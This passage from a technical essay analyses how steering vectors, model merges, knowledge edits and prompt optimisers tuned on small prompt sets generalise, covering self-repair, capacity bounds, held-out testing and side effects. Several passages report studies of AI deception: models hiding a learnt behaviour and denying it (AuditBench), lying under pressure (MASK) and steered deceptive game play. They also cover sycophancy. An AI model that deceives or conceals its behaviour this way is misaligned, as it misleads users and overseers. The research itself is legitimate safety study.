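where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation factors before and after. Removing the head usually makes the activation smaller, so $S/S'$ is slightly above 1 and all remaining contributions grow. With a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a head that had contributed 0.5, the logit falls by only 0.21, although no other component has changed its output.

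Self-repair varied so much from token to token, sometimes overshooting the original effect, that Rushing and Nanda doubted it had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it largely does. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves a neuron at its natural value, $\lambda = -1$ gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

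$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning the component counteracted the signal. In the median case, lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ to within 9% of the component's range, but the response saturated beyond $\lambda = -1$. On this account, the components that appear to repair an ablation were already counteracting the signal, and removing the signal removes what they counteracted.

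This is evidence against transformers being chaotic, at least for moderate changes. The evidence is limited because the lines describe averages over many prompts, the answer is a single word, and the components studied have weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures may not conflict, because they come from different tasks and definitions of compensation.

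Interactions can still be large. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help produce "Mary". The correct name's lead over the other name is 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

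Testing one component at a time easily misses such backups. Gong and colleagues' best ranking of heads from the intact model scored 0.665 at identifying them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the main three were removed scored 0.941. A backup that seems dormant can still fit the straight-line account. For example, if its own contribution is 2 and its slope is −2, it contributes nothing at $\lambda = 1$ and 2 at $\lambda = 0$. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same circuit and found that seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes.

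Compensation can also show up in the text a model writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic. The models sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Llama 3.3 70B did this most often of the models tested, at a rate of 3.8%. A score based on the first few words would miss these recoveries.

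The objection from non-linearity draws on all of this, but it combines three separate claims:

- Having few parameters does not guarantee a low capacity.
- Non-linearity makes even a test on held-out prompts unreliable.
- Results at one strength or on one kind of prompt do not carry over to others.

### One parameter can fit any list of answers

The claim about capacity is mathematically true. Suppose each prompt is represented by a number $x$, and a formula with a single parameter $\omega$ answers yes if $\sin(\omega x)$ is positive and no if it is negative. If the prompts are $x_1 = 0.1$, $x_2 = 0.01$, $x_3 = 0.001$ and so on, some value of $\omega$ gives the right answer to all of them, whatever the right answers are.

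To find it, set $b_i = 1$ if the right answer to prompt $i$ is no and $b_i = 0$ if it is yes, and choose

$$\omega = \pi\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,10^{i}\right)$$

For prompt $j$, the sine's argument is then

$$\omega x_j = \pi\left(10^{-j} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i\,10^{i-j}\right)$$

Terms with $i > j$ add even multiples of $\pi$, which leave the sine unchanged. The term with $i = j$ adds $\pi$ if the right answer is no and nothing if it is yes. The remaining terms add up to more than zero but less than $\pi/9$. So if the right answer is yes, the argument lies just above 0 and the sine is positive, and if it is no, the argument lies just above $\pi$ and the sine is negative.

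For the answers no, yes, no, the formula gives $\omega = 1011\pi$. The three arguments are $101.1\pi$, $10.11\pi$ and $1.011\pi$, and their sines are negative, positive and negative, as required. The same method works for any number of prompts. This one-parameter family therefore has an infinite VC dimension, meaning that it can produce every pattern of answers on some set of any given size.

In 2018, Steven Piantadosi published a smooth one-parameter formula that passes as close as desired to any finite scatter plot. Laurent Boué extended the idea to images and sound in 2019. These results show that having only five parameters does not by itself rule out overfitting.

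Their relevance to steering is more limited, because the parameter in the sine example is really a list of the answers. The last digit of $1011$ is the constant 1, and the digits before it, from right to left, are $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$. Fitting a hundred prompts this way takes a number with about a hundred digits. A 16-bit parameter has only 65,536 values, so it can produce at most that many of the $10^{30}$ patterns, however non-linear the system is. The limit of 31 points for the team's grid follows from the same reasoning.

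The example also relies on an unusually convenient choice of prompts. If they were at $x = 1, 2, 3, 4$ instead, no value of $\omega$ would give the answers yes, yes, no, yes. The formula's answer at $x = 0.1$ also has to change about $10^{99}$ times over the range of $\omega$ needed for a hundred prompts. Nobody has reported a prompt whose answer changes even a hundred times as the steering strength rises, though few people have looked for one.

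### Counting reversals as the strength rises

The number of reversals measures capacity better than the number of parameters does. Suppose the team tunes only the steering strength, and each prompt has its own threshold, below which the model's answer is sycophantic and above which it is not. Prompts that get a non-sycophantic answer without steering have thresholds below zero, and prompts that steering never fixes have infinite thresholds. The thresholds may depend on the prompts in any way, and the answer may change abruptly at each threshold.

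The sycophancy rate at strength $\alpha$ is then the share of prompts whose thresholds lie above $\alpha$. Let $F(\alpha)$ be the share of the whole pool with thresholds at or below $\alpha$, and $\hat F(\alpha)$ the share among $n$ tuning prompts. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz studied the largest difference between two such curves in 1956, and in 1990 Pascal Massart proved the sharp form of their inequality:

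$$P\left(\sup_{\alpha}\,\bigl|\hat F(\alpha) - F(\alpha)\bigr| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The right-hand side is the same as in Hoeffding's inequality for a single configuration. With 100 prompts and 95% confidence, the error is at most 14 points at every strength simultaneously. The team can choose the best of infinitely many strengths after seeing the whole curve, and the same limit applies as for a strength fixed in advance.

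This works because the scores at different strengths share much of their sampling error. If a strength of 3 fixes prompt 17, every higher strength fixes it too. As the strength rises, 100 prompts can therefore produce at most 101 patterns of fixed and unfixed prompts, compared with $10^{30}$ in the sine example.

Now suppose a prompt can fail again at a higher strength, because the model starts agreeing again or produces gibberish. Each prompt then has one threshold for the improvement and another for the breakdown. The success rate at any strength is the share of prompts past their improvement threshold minus the share past their breakdown threshold. Applying the inequality to the curve for each share, with half the tolerated failure probability for each, limits each error to 14.8 points and the total error to about 30 points.

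In general, if the mark on a prompt can change up to $r$ times, starting from a sycophantic answer, the limit is

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2r/\delta)}{2n}}$$

| Changes allowed per prompt | Limit with 100 prompts (points) | Limit with 1,000 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 9 |
| 3 | 46 | 15 |
| 5 | 81 | 26 |

Adding the errors of separate curves is crude, so the limits for several changes are probably too pessimistic. The team can also avoid the problem by testing only 20 strengths, because counting configurations then gives a limit of 18 points, no matter how often the marks reverse between those strengths.

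In this calculation, a non-linear response raises the limit only if it reverses direction as strength increases, for example when compensation overshoots or the model breaks down. A response that rises slowly, then steeply, then saturates still crosses its threshold only once. Self-repair that cancels 70% of a push just moves that crossing to a higher strength.

With several parameters, each prompt's threshold becomes a boundary in the space of configurations. If the lead of the sycophantic answer changed linearly with all five parameters, the boundaries would be flat, and 100 of them would divide the space into at most 79 million regions, each with its own pattern of marks. Interactions between parameters bend the boundaries. If products of two parameters also matter, a theorem Hugh Warren proved in 1968 still limits the number of patterns to about $10^{13}$. That is far more than the 3.2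 million points on the team's grid, but a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{30}$ conceivable patterns for 100 prompts.

The team can check how often marks reverse by running its prompts at closely spaced strengths and counting the changes. Marks on multiple-choice answers will probably reverse least often, because each depends on only one comparison between logits. Marks on long answers may reverse more often, since a slight change in strength can alter an early word and so the rest of the answer. The narrow peaks that Robertson and colleagues found for some behaviours are a reason to check before assuming a single threshold.

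### Prompts that move the wrong way

A single threshold also works only if steering pushes every prompt in the intended direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this fails in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They derived a vector for each of 36 multiple-choice datasets about a model's personality and attitudes, and added it at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat with a strength of 1. On held-out questions from the same dataset, they measured the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, with and without steering.

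Steering increased the lead on average but reduced it on about a third of the questions, and that share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A smaller lead does not always change the answer, so the share of answers that switched the wrong way must have been lower. Where such switches do occur, the 14-point limit no longer applies. The 30-point limit applies to them because a prompt that starts out fine and becomes sycophantic counts as one that has already passed its improvement threshold and later breaks down.

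Braun and colleagues found two properties of the activations that predicted which datasets would respond well to steering. One was how closely the activation differences used to compute the steering vector agreed in direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between each difference and their average. When they agreed more closely, steering worked better and failed on fewer questions.

The other is how well activations for the two kinds of answer separate along the steering vector. The measure is

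$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along the vector and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations. When the groups overlap, adding the same vector to every activation moves some of them too far and others not far enough.

Braun's thesis analyses the same model and datasets as the earlier paper in more detail, so its agreement with that paper is not an independent replication. It shows that the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, so steering more likely fails because they point in different directions and partly cancel when averaged. If they all have length $L$, the steering vector's length is $L$ times their average cosine with it. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an average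 cosine of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, which implies an average cosine below 0.25.

Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. No method was clearly best. According to the thesis, the same datasets tended to be easy or hard for all seven methods, with correlations often above 0.8, but correlations on individual questions were much weaker and sometimes negative. A team that picks the best of several vectors may therefore increase the selection bias while improving average performance only slightly.

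These results fit Braun's view that a single fixed vector is too crude for some behaviours, but do not establish it. Braun did not test a more flexible method for comparison and used the same layer for every behaviour, so part of the difference between datasets could come from a poor choice of layer. Braun also acknowledges in the thesis that the link between geometry and steerability is a correlation.

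One of Braun's comparisons is vulnerable to overfitting. For a poorly steerable dataset, the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering vector but hardly at all along directions found by linear classifiers. Braun measured this separation on the same activations used to fit the classifiers. Each classifier had 1,000 activations to separate, each consisting of 4,096 numbers. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly, even if their labels are random. Testing whether the classifiers found a better direction than the steering vector would require new activations.

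### Why held-out testing still works

The team can still measure the true rate on new prompts from the same source when the model is non-linear. Once the team has frozen the configuration, each new prompt run through the modified model produces a mark of 0 or 1. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of these marks and the independence of the prompts, so it holds even if the model contains thresholds, self-repair or a table of memorised answers.

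The sine formula is an extreme example of this. Suppose that a pool contains ten thousand numbers of the form $10^{-i}$ and that coin tosses decide the right answers. Someone draws a hundred of them, chooses $\omega$ to fit and scores 100%. The formula is right about half the time on the rest of the pool, so the generalisation gap is about 50 points. Testing the formula on 100 held-out numbers would reveal the gap, because the score would be within 14 points of the true rate at least 95% of the time.

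In that example, non-linearity makes the tuning score useless, but the held-out score is still as accurate as it would be for any other system. Held-out prompts are therefore more important for a highly non-linear modification than for a simple one, but estimating the average rate with the same precision doesn't require more of them.

The result applies only to the exact configuration the team tested. If someone later changes the strength from 4.0 to 4.2, a prompt with a threshold of 4.1 gets a different answer. Changing the layer or the token sampling method, or adding another modification, can have similar effects.

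### Other strengths and other prompts

The strongest part of the objection is that results at one strength do not carry over to another. The inequality for thresholds compares the observed and true rates at each strength, so it gives no useful information about a strength at which nobody ran the prompts. Interpolating between nearby tested strengths can be reasonable. Ahmad and colleagues predicted the effects of intermediate doses well, but their straight-line predictions failed beyond the natural range of the activations, and they note that steering with a multiplier above one can exceed that range.

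Normalisation alone can make a linear extrapolation give an impossible value. In the earlier example, a strength of 1 produced a component of 0.10 along the steering vector. Extrapolating linearly to a strength of 40 gives 4.0, but the component can never exceed 1. A team that saw sycophancy fall steadily between strengths of 1 and 5 could not infer what would happen at 10.

Results for one modification are also a poor guide to another of similar size. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads in GPT-2 Small whose removal did about as much damage as removing the original three and changed the output by a similar amount. Removing these sets did not expose the backup heads, and the ranking score fell from about 0.94 to 0.40, worse than guessing. How later layers respond depends on which signal changed as well as on the size of the change.

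New kinds of prompt can shift the thresholds. The thesis suggests this may happen because the required steering strength varies between prompts, because a different context changes how the model represents the behaviour, or because strong steering produces activations unlike any from training. Tan and colleagues' finding that steering often transfers poorly to reworded prompts is consistent with all three explanations.

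Even a modest shift in thresholds between prompt sources can change the result a lot. Suppose that every prompt starts out sycophantic and that the thresholds in the tuning source follow a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A strength of 4.5 then fixes 84% of the prompts. If the mean threshold in another source is 5, with the same spread, the same strength fixes only 16%. With a standard deviation of 2.5 in both sources, the drop would be from 58% to 42%. The steeper response that comes from a narrow spread makes a modification look impressive on the tuning prompts, but also makes it more sensitive to a change of source.

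## How tuned changes inside the model fare on new prompts

Threshold calculations can explain how a tuned modification could fail on new prompts, but measuring how often it fails requires tests. Researchers have run these tests on steering vectors, merged models and edited facts. The results are fairly reassuring for new prompts from the same source, but mixed for other prompts about the same behaviour. The worst unexpected effects are on abilities that the search didn't score.

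### Steering on new questions from the same source

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of how well steering vectors work on new prompts. They built vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, using 40% of each dataset to derive the vector and 10% to choose the layer, and held out the other 50% for testing. Most of the datasets contain 1,000 questions, so they usually chose the layer using about 100 questions, the same number as the team has tuning prompts.

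They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the intended answer's lead in logits. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of the line relating that lead to strength. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength adds 2 logits to the lead.

The slopes varied widely between questions in the same dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, meaning that steering moved the model away from the intended answer on those questions. Tan and colleagues computed the slopes from logits without sampling any tokens, so decoding noise can't explain this. Braun and colleagues later found a similar problem on about a third of questions, using the same Llama model and layer.

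Overfitting the choice of layer probably doesn't explain why the vectors were unreliable. The best layer was so consistent across datasets that Tan and colleagues fixed it for all later experiments, at layer 13 for Llama 2-7B-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B. If the sweeps had fit the quirks of 100 questions, they would have picked different layers for different datasets.

Part of the variation came from the question format. Many vectors pushed harder towards one letter or word, even though the target answer was A as often as B, and Yes as often as No where those were the options. The vector for a dataset about accepting correction worked better when the target was B, while one for a dataset about self-awareness worked better when it was A. If 60 of 100 tuning questions happened to have B as the target, the correction vector would look better than it was.

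*Sweep Less, Steer More* comes closer to the running example because it tunes the strength as well as the layer. Its full sweep covers 110 settings (22 layers at five strengths) for each of five behaviours and three models. The multiple-choice version uses 300 questions to compute the vector, 50 to choose the setting and another 50 to test it. The open-ended version uses 128, 32 and 32 prompts for the same steps. The gains on test questions were often large. On Gemma 2 9B, the share of answers preferring a small immediate reward rose from 24% to 98%, and the share of sycophantic answers, which the experiment tried to increase, rose from 54% to 78%.

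The paper mainly proposes a shorter sweep. It ranks the layers by $d'$, which measures how well the two kinds of activation separate along the vector, and tries the five strengths only at the top three layers. These 15 runs recovered a median of 97% of the full sweep's improvement on multiple-choice questions. For open-ended answers, the median was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens supplied the activations.

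In the same comparison, trying 110 settings on so few prompts did no more harm than trying 15. Across 60 combinations of model, behaviour and way of building the vector, the setting chosen from the full sweep never scored worse on the test prompts than the one chosen from the short sweep.

That record is surprisingly good. In seven of the 60 combinations, the full sweep won by only one or two points, on tests of 32 or 50 prompts. If chance decided such small differences, all seven would favour the full sweep less than 1% of the time. According to the paper, the validation prompts alone determined the choice of setting. Either the settings ranked almost identically on both sets of prompts, or the test scores influenced which setting counted as best.

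Some of the chosen settings still did badly. Steering was meant to make Llama 3.1 8B more sycophantic, but the setting chosen by the short sweep reduced its sycophantic answers from 86% of the test questions without steering to 82%. That is a difference of two questions out of 50, which may be chance, and a test of that size can establish little about one behaviour on one model.

### Whether a small set is enough to choose a layer

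Herbster and colleagues defend sweeping on a small set of prompts by pointing to the large differences between layers. Their sweep varied layer and strength, and also compared steering all tokens with steering only the model's response.

The argument holds for finding a good region of layers, since very early and very late layers responded poorly. The reported margins of error on the 112 honesty scenarios are about 3 points. If these are standard errors, 20 scenarios would give standard errors of about 7 points, which is small enough to distinguish a layer that scores 75 from one that scores 30, but too large to distinguish layer 26 from a neighbour that is truly 3 points worse. Choosing that neighbour would lower the true score by only 3 points.

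A small set of scenarios can be good enough for choosing a layer but still give a poor estimate of how well that layer works. Suppose 20 settings are about equally good and their results on the same scenario have a correlation of 0.8. By the formula for correlated trials, the best score would be about 2 points too high on 112 scenarios and about 6 points too high on 20.

The argument is also weaker for the simplest method, which adds the same vector to every token. Herbster and colleagues describe its performance as brittle, with sharp drops after small changes in layer or strength. It worked best at layer 29 for compassion, the other trait they tested, but at high strengths the text became much less coherent beyond layer 30. A small set of prompts would reveal a drop this large, but on other prompts the drop might start a layer earlier.

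To confirm the choice of layer, Herbster and colleagues compared the steered answers with honest ones by sentence similarity, a measure that doesn't depend on the judge model. Similarity peaked around layers 23 to 26, which is good evidence that the judge's scores weren't arbitrary. But the comparison used the same scenarios, so it can't show that the same layer would work best on other scenarios.

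### Merging models on a reduced set of problems

Crisostomi (2026) shows in *Model Merging* that, under standard assumptions, the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base behaves like a gradient of the training loss. A mixing weight then acts like a step size, scaling a direction that the fine-tuning data already set, much as a steering strength scales a fixed vector.

Evolutionary merging finds the mixing weights by trial and error. It starts with random weights, scores each merged model on a set of problems, keeps the better ones, and combines or slightly alters them to make new ones. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, calculate that an earlier search by Akiba and colleagues, which ran 1,000 trials, would take over a month on one consumer graphics card. Their method reduces the computation needed for scoring by a factor of about 50, mainly by using a random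 sample of the problems.

To make up for the smaller sample, they borrow item response theory from educational testing, where it serves to compare students who answered different questions. The theory gives model $m$ a list of abilities $\gamma_m$, and problem $i$ a list of required abilities $\alpha_i$ and a difficulty $\beta_i$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{im} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\alpha_i \cdot \gamma_m + \beta_i)}$$

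The estimate for a merged model takes four steps:

1. Public leaderboard results supply $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ for every problem.
2. Each source model answers the full dataset once, which gives its abilities.
3. The merged model answers only the sample. Its abilities are assumed to be a weighted sum of the source models' abilities, and its answers determine the weights.
4. The formula predicts how often the merged model would be right on the remaining problems.

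The estimated accuracy combines the observed and predicted results in proportion to the number of problems:

$$\hat Z = \frac{n}{N}\,(\text{share correct on the } n \text{ sampled problems}) + \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)(\text{mean prediction on the rest})$$

Suppose a merged model solves 55 of 100 sampled problems and the formula predicts 48% on the other 900. The estimate is $0.1 \times 55 + 0.9 \times 48 = 48.7\%$. A lucky score on the sample therefore affects the estimate much less than it would affect a plain average, which should reduce selection bias. Some bias remains because the same lucky answers also influence the estimated abilities and hence the prediction. A second version of the estimator gives extra weight to the raw score, which makes the estimate more sensitive to luck.

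Mencattini and colleagues tested the estimators on six merged models and five benchmarks. The estimators had smaller errors than a plain average, even with only about 1.5% of the problems. This test shows how accurate the estimate is for a given merge, but the winner of a long search will tend to have a larger error, because the search favours merges with estimates that are too high.

Their theory does not account for this effect. According to one of their theorems, if each merge's score on a random sample is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, then the best sample score will, on average, be within $\varepsilon$ of the best true score. The earlier example of 200 independent configurations is a counterexample. With a true failure rate of 10% and 100 prompts, each configuration's score is off by about 2.4 points on average, but the best of the 200 is off by 7.2 points. The conclusion requires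 a limit on the largest error among all the merges, not just on each merge's average error. With such a limit, the winner's true score is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best available.

Mencattini and colleagues merged a model trained for maths in English with models trained for other languages, and counted an answer only if it was correct and in the right language. On translated versions of GSM8K, the merged models' accuracy was 10–20% higher than either source model's. For Japanese, the search for the best merge used about 2% of the data. The resulting model beat those made with standard merging recipes but scored lower than the one found using the full dataset, although the paper's introduction describes the two as matching.

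In another experiment, they merged four language-specific models into one and tested it on translations of ARC, a set of school science questions:

| Language | Language-specific model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 61% | 69% |
| English | 75% | 79% |
| German | 61% | 72% |
| Dutch | 50% | 69% |

To check that the gains on GSM8K didn't come from fitting a small sample, they also merged the Italian model with itself and found no improvement. This is a weak control because interpolating between two identical sets of weights gives the same model at every mixing weight, so a search has little to overfit. A better control would merge models that differ but have no complementary skills.

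### The experiment that is missing

The experiment most similar to the running example is a case study by Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Mergenetic*, a software library for evolutionary merging. They repeated the Japanese merge with a sample of 100 problems, and the merged model's accuracy was again 10–20% higher than its components'. The library's example script tunes two mixing weights with a population of 10 over 50 generations, or about 500 trials, then scores the best merges on an unseen test set. So tuning a few numbers on a hundred prompts can produce a model that is really better.

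What the case study leaves open is how much the search overstated the improvement. A gain of 10–20% on new problems is compatible with a much larger gain on the 100 tuning problems. The steering experiments each lack something else:

| Experiment | Tuning prompts | What the search varied | Settings tried | Test prompts from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | about 100 per dataset | layer | all layers | about 500 per dataset |
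| *Sweep Less, Steer More*, multiple choice | 50 | layer and strength | 110 | 50 |
| *Sweep Less, Steer More*, open-ended | 32 | layer and strength | 110 | 32 |
| Herbster and colleagues, honesty | 112 | layer, strength and which tokens to steer | 400 to 560 per method, for each choice of tokens | no separate set |
| Minut and colleagues | 100 | mixing weights | an evolutionary search | yes |

The team needs to know the difference between the winner's score on about 100 tuning prompts and its score on fresh prompts from the same source, after hundreds of adaptive trials over a few parameters. None of these papers reports it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* could have supplied something close to it by printing the validation scores next to the test scores. The nearest measurement is still the gap of 3 to 5 points from the tuning runs on tabular data, which used a different kind of model.

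### Other prompts that test the same behaviour

Tan and colleagues also varied the prompts by adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. They put it either at the start of the user's message or in a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer gives a model. They derived the vectors either from the original prompts or from prompts with a system instruction that contradicted the one in the user's message.

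Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly worked well on the changed ones. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability on the two sets of prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean an identical order. A high rank correlation doesn't rule out a general decline, and average steerability did fall, especially for Qwen. On some datasets, it was far lower than the original results suggested.

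Datasets that steered well on one model tended to steer well on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both kinds of prompt, but the relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46 between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer). Tan and colleagues consider this a problem for steering, because people usually want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

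Herbster and colleagues have stronger evidence of transfer. MASK, a benchmark written by another group, tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. They ran it with the settings they had already chosen:

| Method on Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty score on the 112 tuning scenarios (out of 100) | Honest answers on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | 77.1% |
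| Raise low values to a target | 77 | 81.2% |
| Reflect low values across the threshold | 62 | 75.5% |

The two columns use different scales, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable. But MASK wasn't used in the sweep, so luck on the tuning scenarios can't explain an improvement of more than 20 points there. The differences between methods did not transfer as well. The reflection method trailed the uniform method by 13 points on the tuning scenarios but by less than 2 on MASK. Within MASK, the gains ranged from large on questions about known facts to more modest on questions about statistics.

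### Edits that fit their own prompt

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question, for instance that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It is a more extreme case than the team's, since it fits thousands or even millions of numbers to a single fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, which changes one weight matrix, and compared it with fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL. They checked whether the model preferred the new answer to the old one on the edited prompt and its paraphrases, and whether it still preferred the true answer for related subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris.

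| Method | New answer on the edited prompt | New answer on paraphrases | True answer for related subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 88% | 40% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the weight change | 99% | 49% | 70% |
| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

ROME and the two kinds of fine-tuning perform alike on the edited prompt. The first kind of fine-tuning also makes the model place other landmarks in Rome. The limited kind does much less damage but fails on half of the paraphrases, so the model has mostly learnt one sentence. A search that scored only the edited prompt would not favour ROME over either kind of fine-tuning.

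An edited model can score well on paraphrases and still be overfit. In *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, Mengqi Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that edited models often give the new answer to questions that merely involve the edited fact. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, a model might answer "Rome" when asked which language people speak around the tower. They call this "editing overfit" and attribute it to training each edit on a direct link between one prompt and one answer. They also found that common remedies for overfitting did little to prevent it.

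### Steering on other tasks

The honesty vector also affected tasks that look nothing like the scenarios in which a model admits a mistake. In AuditBench, an investigating model tries to identify a hidden behaviour that another model has learnt and denies having. It succeeded 42–44% of the time without steering and 83–91% of the time with the honesty vector. With an earlier honesty-steering tool, the rate was only 35–39%, so success on such a distant task depends heavily on how the vector is built and applied.

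Another test gave a more mixed result. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too. Steering then raised its honesty on MASK from 46% to between 75% and 79%, well above the level before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning had also raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and steering cut that rate by less than half, to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

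In the deception game *Among Us*, the other players had a 95% win rate against impostors steered with the target method, but some of that may come from the impostors having become worse players. Herbster and colleagues attribute the higher win rates under both steering methods to the impostors' honesty, on the grounds that neither method causes a measurable loss of ability. On their own benchmarks, however, the target method did considerable damage to Llama at the strength they selected. The 80% win rate with the reflection method is better evidence of honesty.

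### Side effects as a second fitted score

At its chosen honesty setting, the target method lowered Llama's accuracy from 82.2% to 65.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. This setting had passed the coherence check with a score of 87, above the minimum of 85.5.

The check did not detect the problem because a judge model rated only the fluency, structure and grammar of answers to the honesty scenarios. A model can lose much of its knowledge of chemistry and still explain its failures in good English. The improbability of the steered text under the unsteered model did not reveal the problem either, because for this method it was lowest near the chosen setting.

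Herbster and colleagues trace the loss to the threshold that decides which tokens to steer. On Llama, many tokens in ordinary exam questions fall below the honesty threshold, so the method steers text that needs no correction. The reflection method makes smaller changes to tokens just below the threshold, and it lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the target method preserved the model's abilities. A side effect measured on one model does not reliably predict the side effect on another.

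Even a relevant check becomes less reliable when the search uses it. The search selects configurations for low measured drift as well as low measured sycophancy, so selection bias also affects the winner's drift score. Requiring a minimum score also introduces this bias. Suppose ten settings have a true coherence of 84, just below the minimum of 85.5, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.4 points. Each setting then has a 14% chance of passing, and if the errors are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one passes.

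Easy prompts make a drift check less sensitive. Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 99.9% to the right answer on a unit conversion, and steering reduces that answer's logit by 1. The probability falls only to 99.7%, and the KL divergence is about 0.0007. On a harder question where the right answer starts at 60%, the same change reduces it to 36%. The model now gets the question wrong, and the divergence is 0.12, more than 150 times as large. If most of the team's drift prompts are like the first question, the average divergence will stay close to zero while the model gets many of the harder ones wrong.

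The knowledge-editing method ROME is an extreme example of a narrow check. It computes its KL penalty on only one prompt per edit, the subject's name followed by "is a". In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), Wanli Yang and colleagues showed that even one edit can make a model's performance collapse across many benchmarks.

Longer conversations can reveal damage that single answers don't show. Herbster and colleagues scored only single answers during their search, then ran ten-turn conversations in which the steered model comforted a distressed user. With the uniform method, the share of repeated four-token sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to about 18%, and coherence declined from turn to turn. The reflection method remained stable.

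The team's two scores also don't test whether the model contradicts users who are right. Every tuning prompt contains a mistaken belief, so disagreeing is always right, and the drift prompts about cups and tides contain no beliefs. Tan and colleagues found a bias towards Yes or No in many vectors, which suggests what could go wrong. A configuration that merely made "No" more likely would score well on the tuning prompts and on every held-out prompt from the same pool, with little measured drift. The team would discover that it also contradicts correct users only by including prompts in which the user's belief is true.

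## What happens when text prompts are tuned on small sets

Unlike the steering and merging experiments, studies of automatic prompt optimisation often report scores on both the tuning examples and new ones. In these studies, a program rewrites the instructions that a model receives with every question and keeps the version that scores best on a few dozen to a few hundred examples. The examples correspond to the team's tuning prompts, and the instructions to its five intervention parameters.

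Text can encode far more than five numbers. Choosing one of the 3.2 million configurations in the team's grid takes 21.6 bits, while freely choosing just two tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 33. An optimiser can use this freedom to fit the test examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026), accuracy on the test examples reached 95.3% when the optimiser used them as feedback, compared with 73.4% when they were withheld.

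If instructions tuned on a few dozen examples also work on new ones, steering with only five tuned numbers probably won't fail through memorisation either. A failure of the instructions would be weaker evidence about steering, because it may come from a capacity to memorise examples that five numbers lack.

### How one optimiser works

Lumer and colleagues tuned their research agent with GEPA, an optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues published in 2025. The agent has two sets of instructions, one for a model that plans and writes the report and one for a model that searches for sources. The search works like this:

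1. Score the starting instructions on 24 validation tasks.
2. Pick one of the surviving candidates. A candidate can survive by doing well on some of the validation tasks, even if its average isn't the highest.
3. Run the agent with that candidate on three training tasks. Record its reasoning, its searches and the judges' comments on its weakest citations.
4. Give these records to another model, the reflector, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the two sets of instructions.
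5. Score the new candidate on the validation tasks.
6. Return to step 2 until the agent has completed 240 runs, then keep the candidate with the best validation average.

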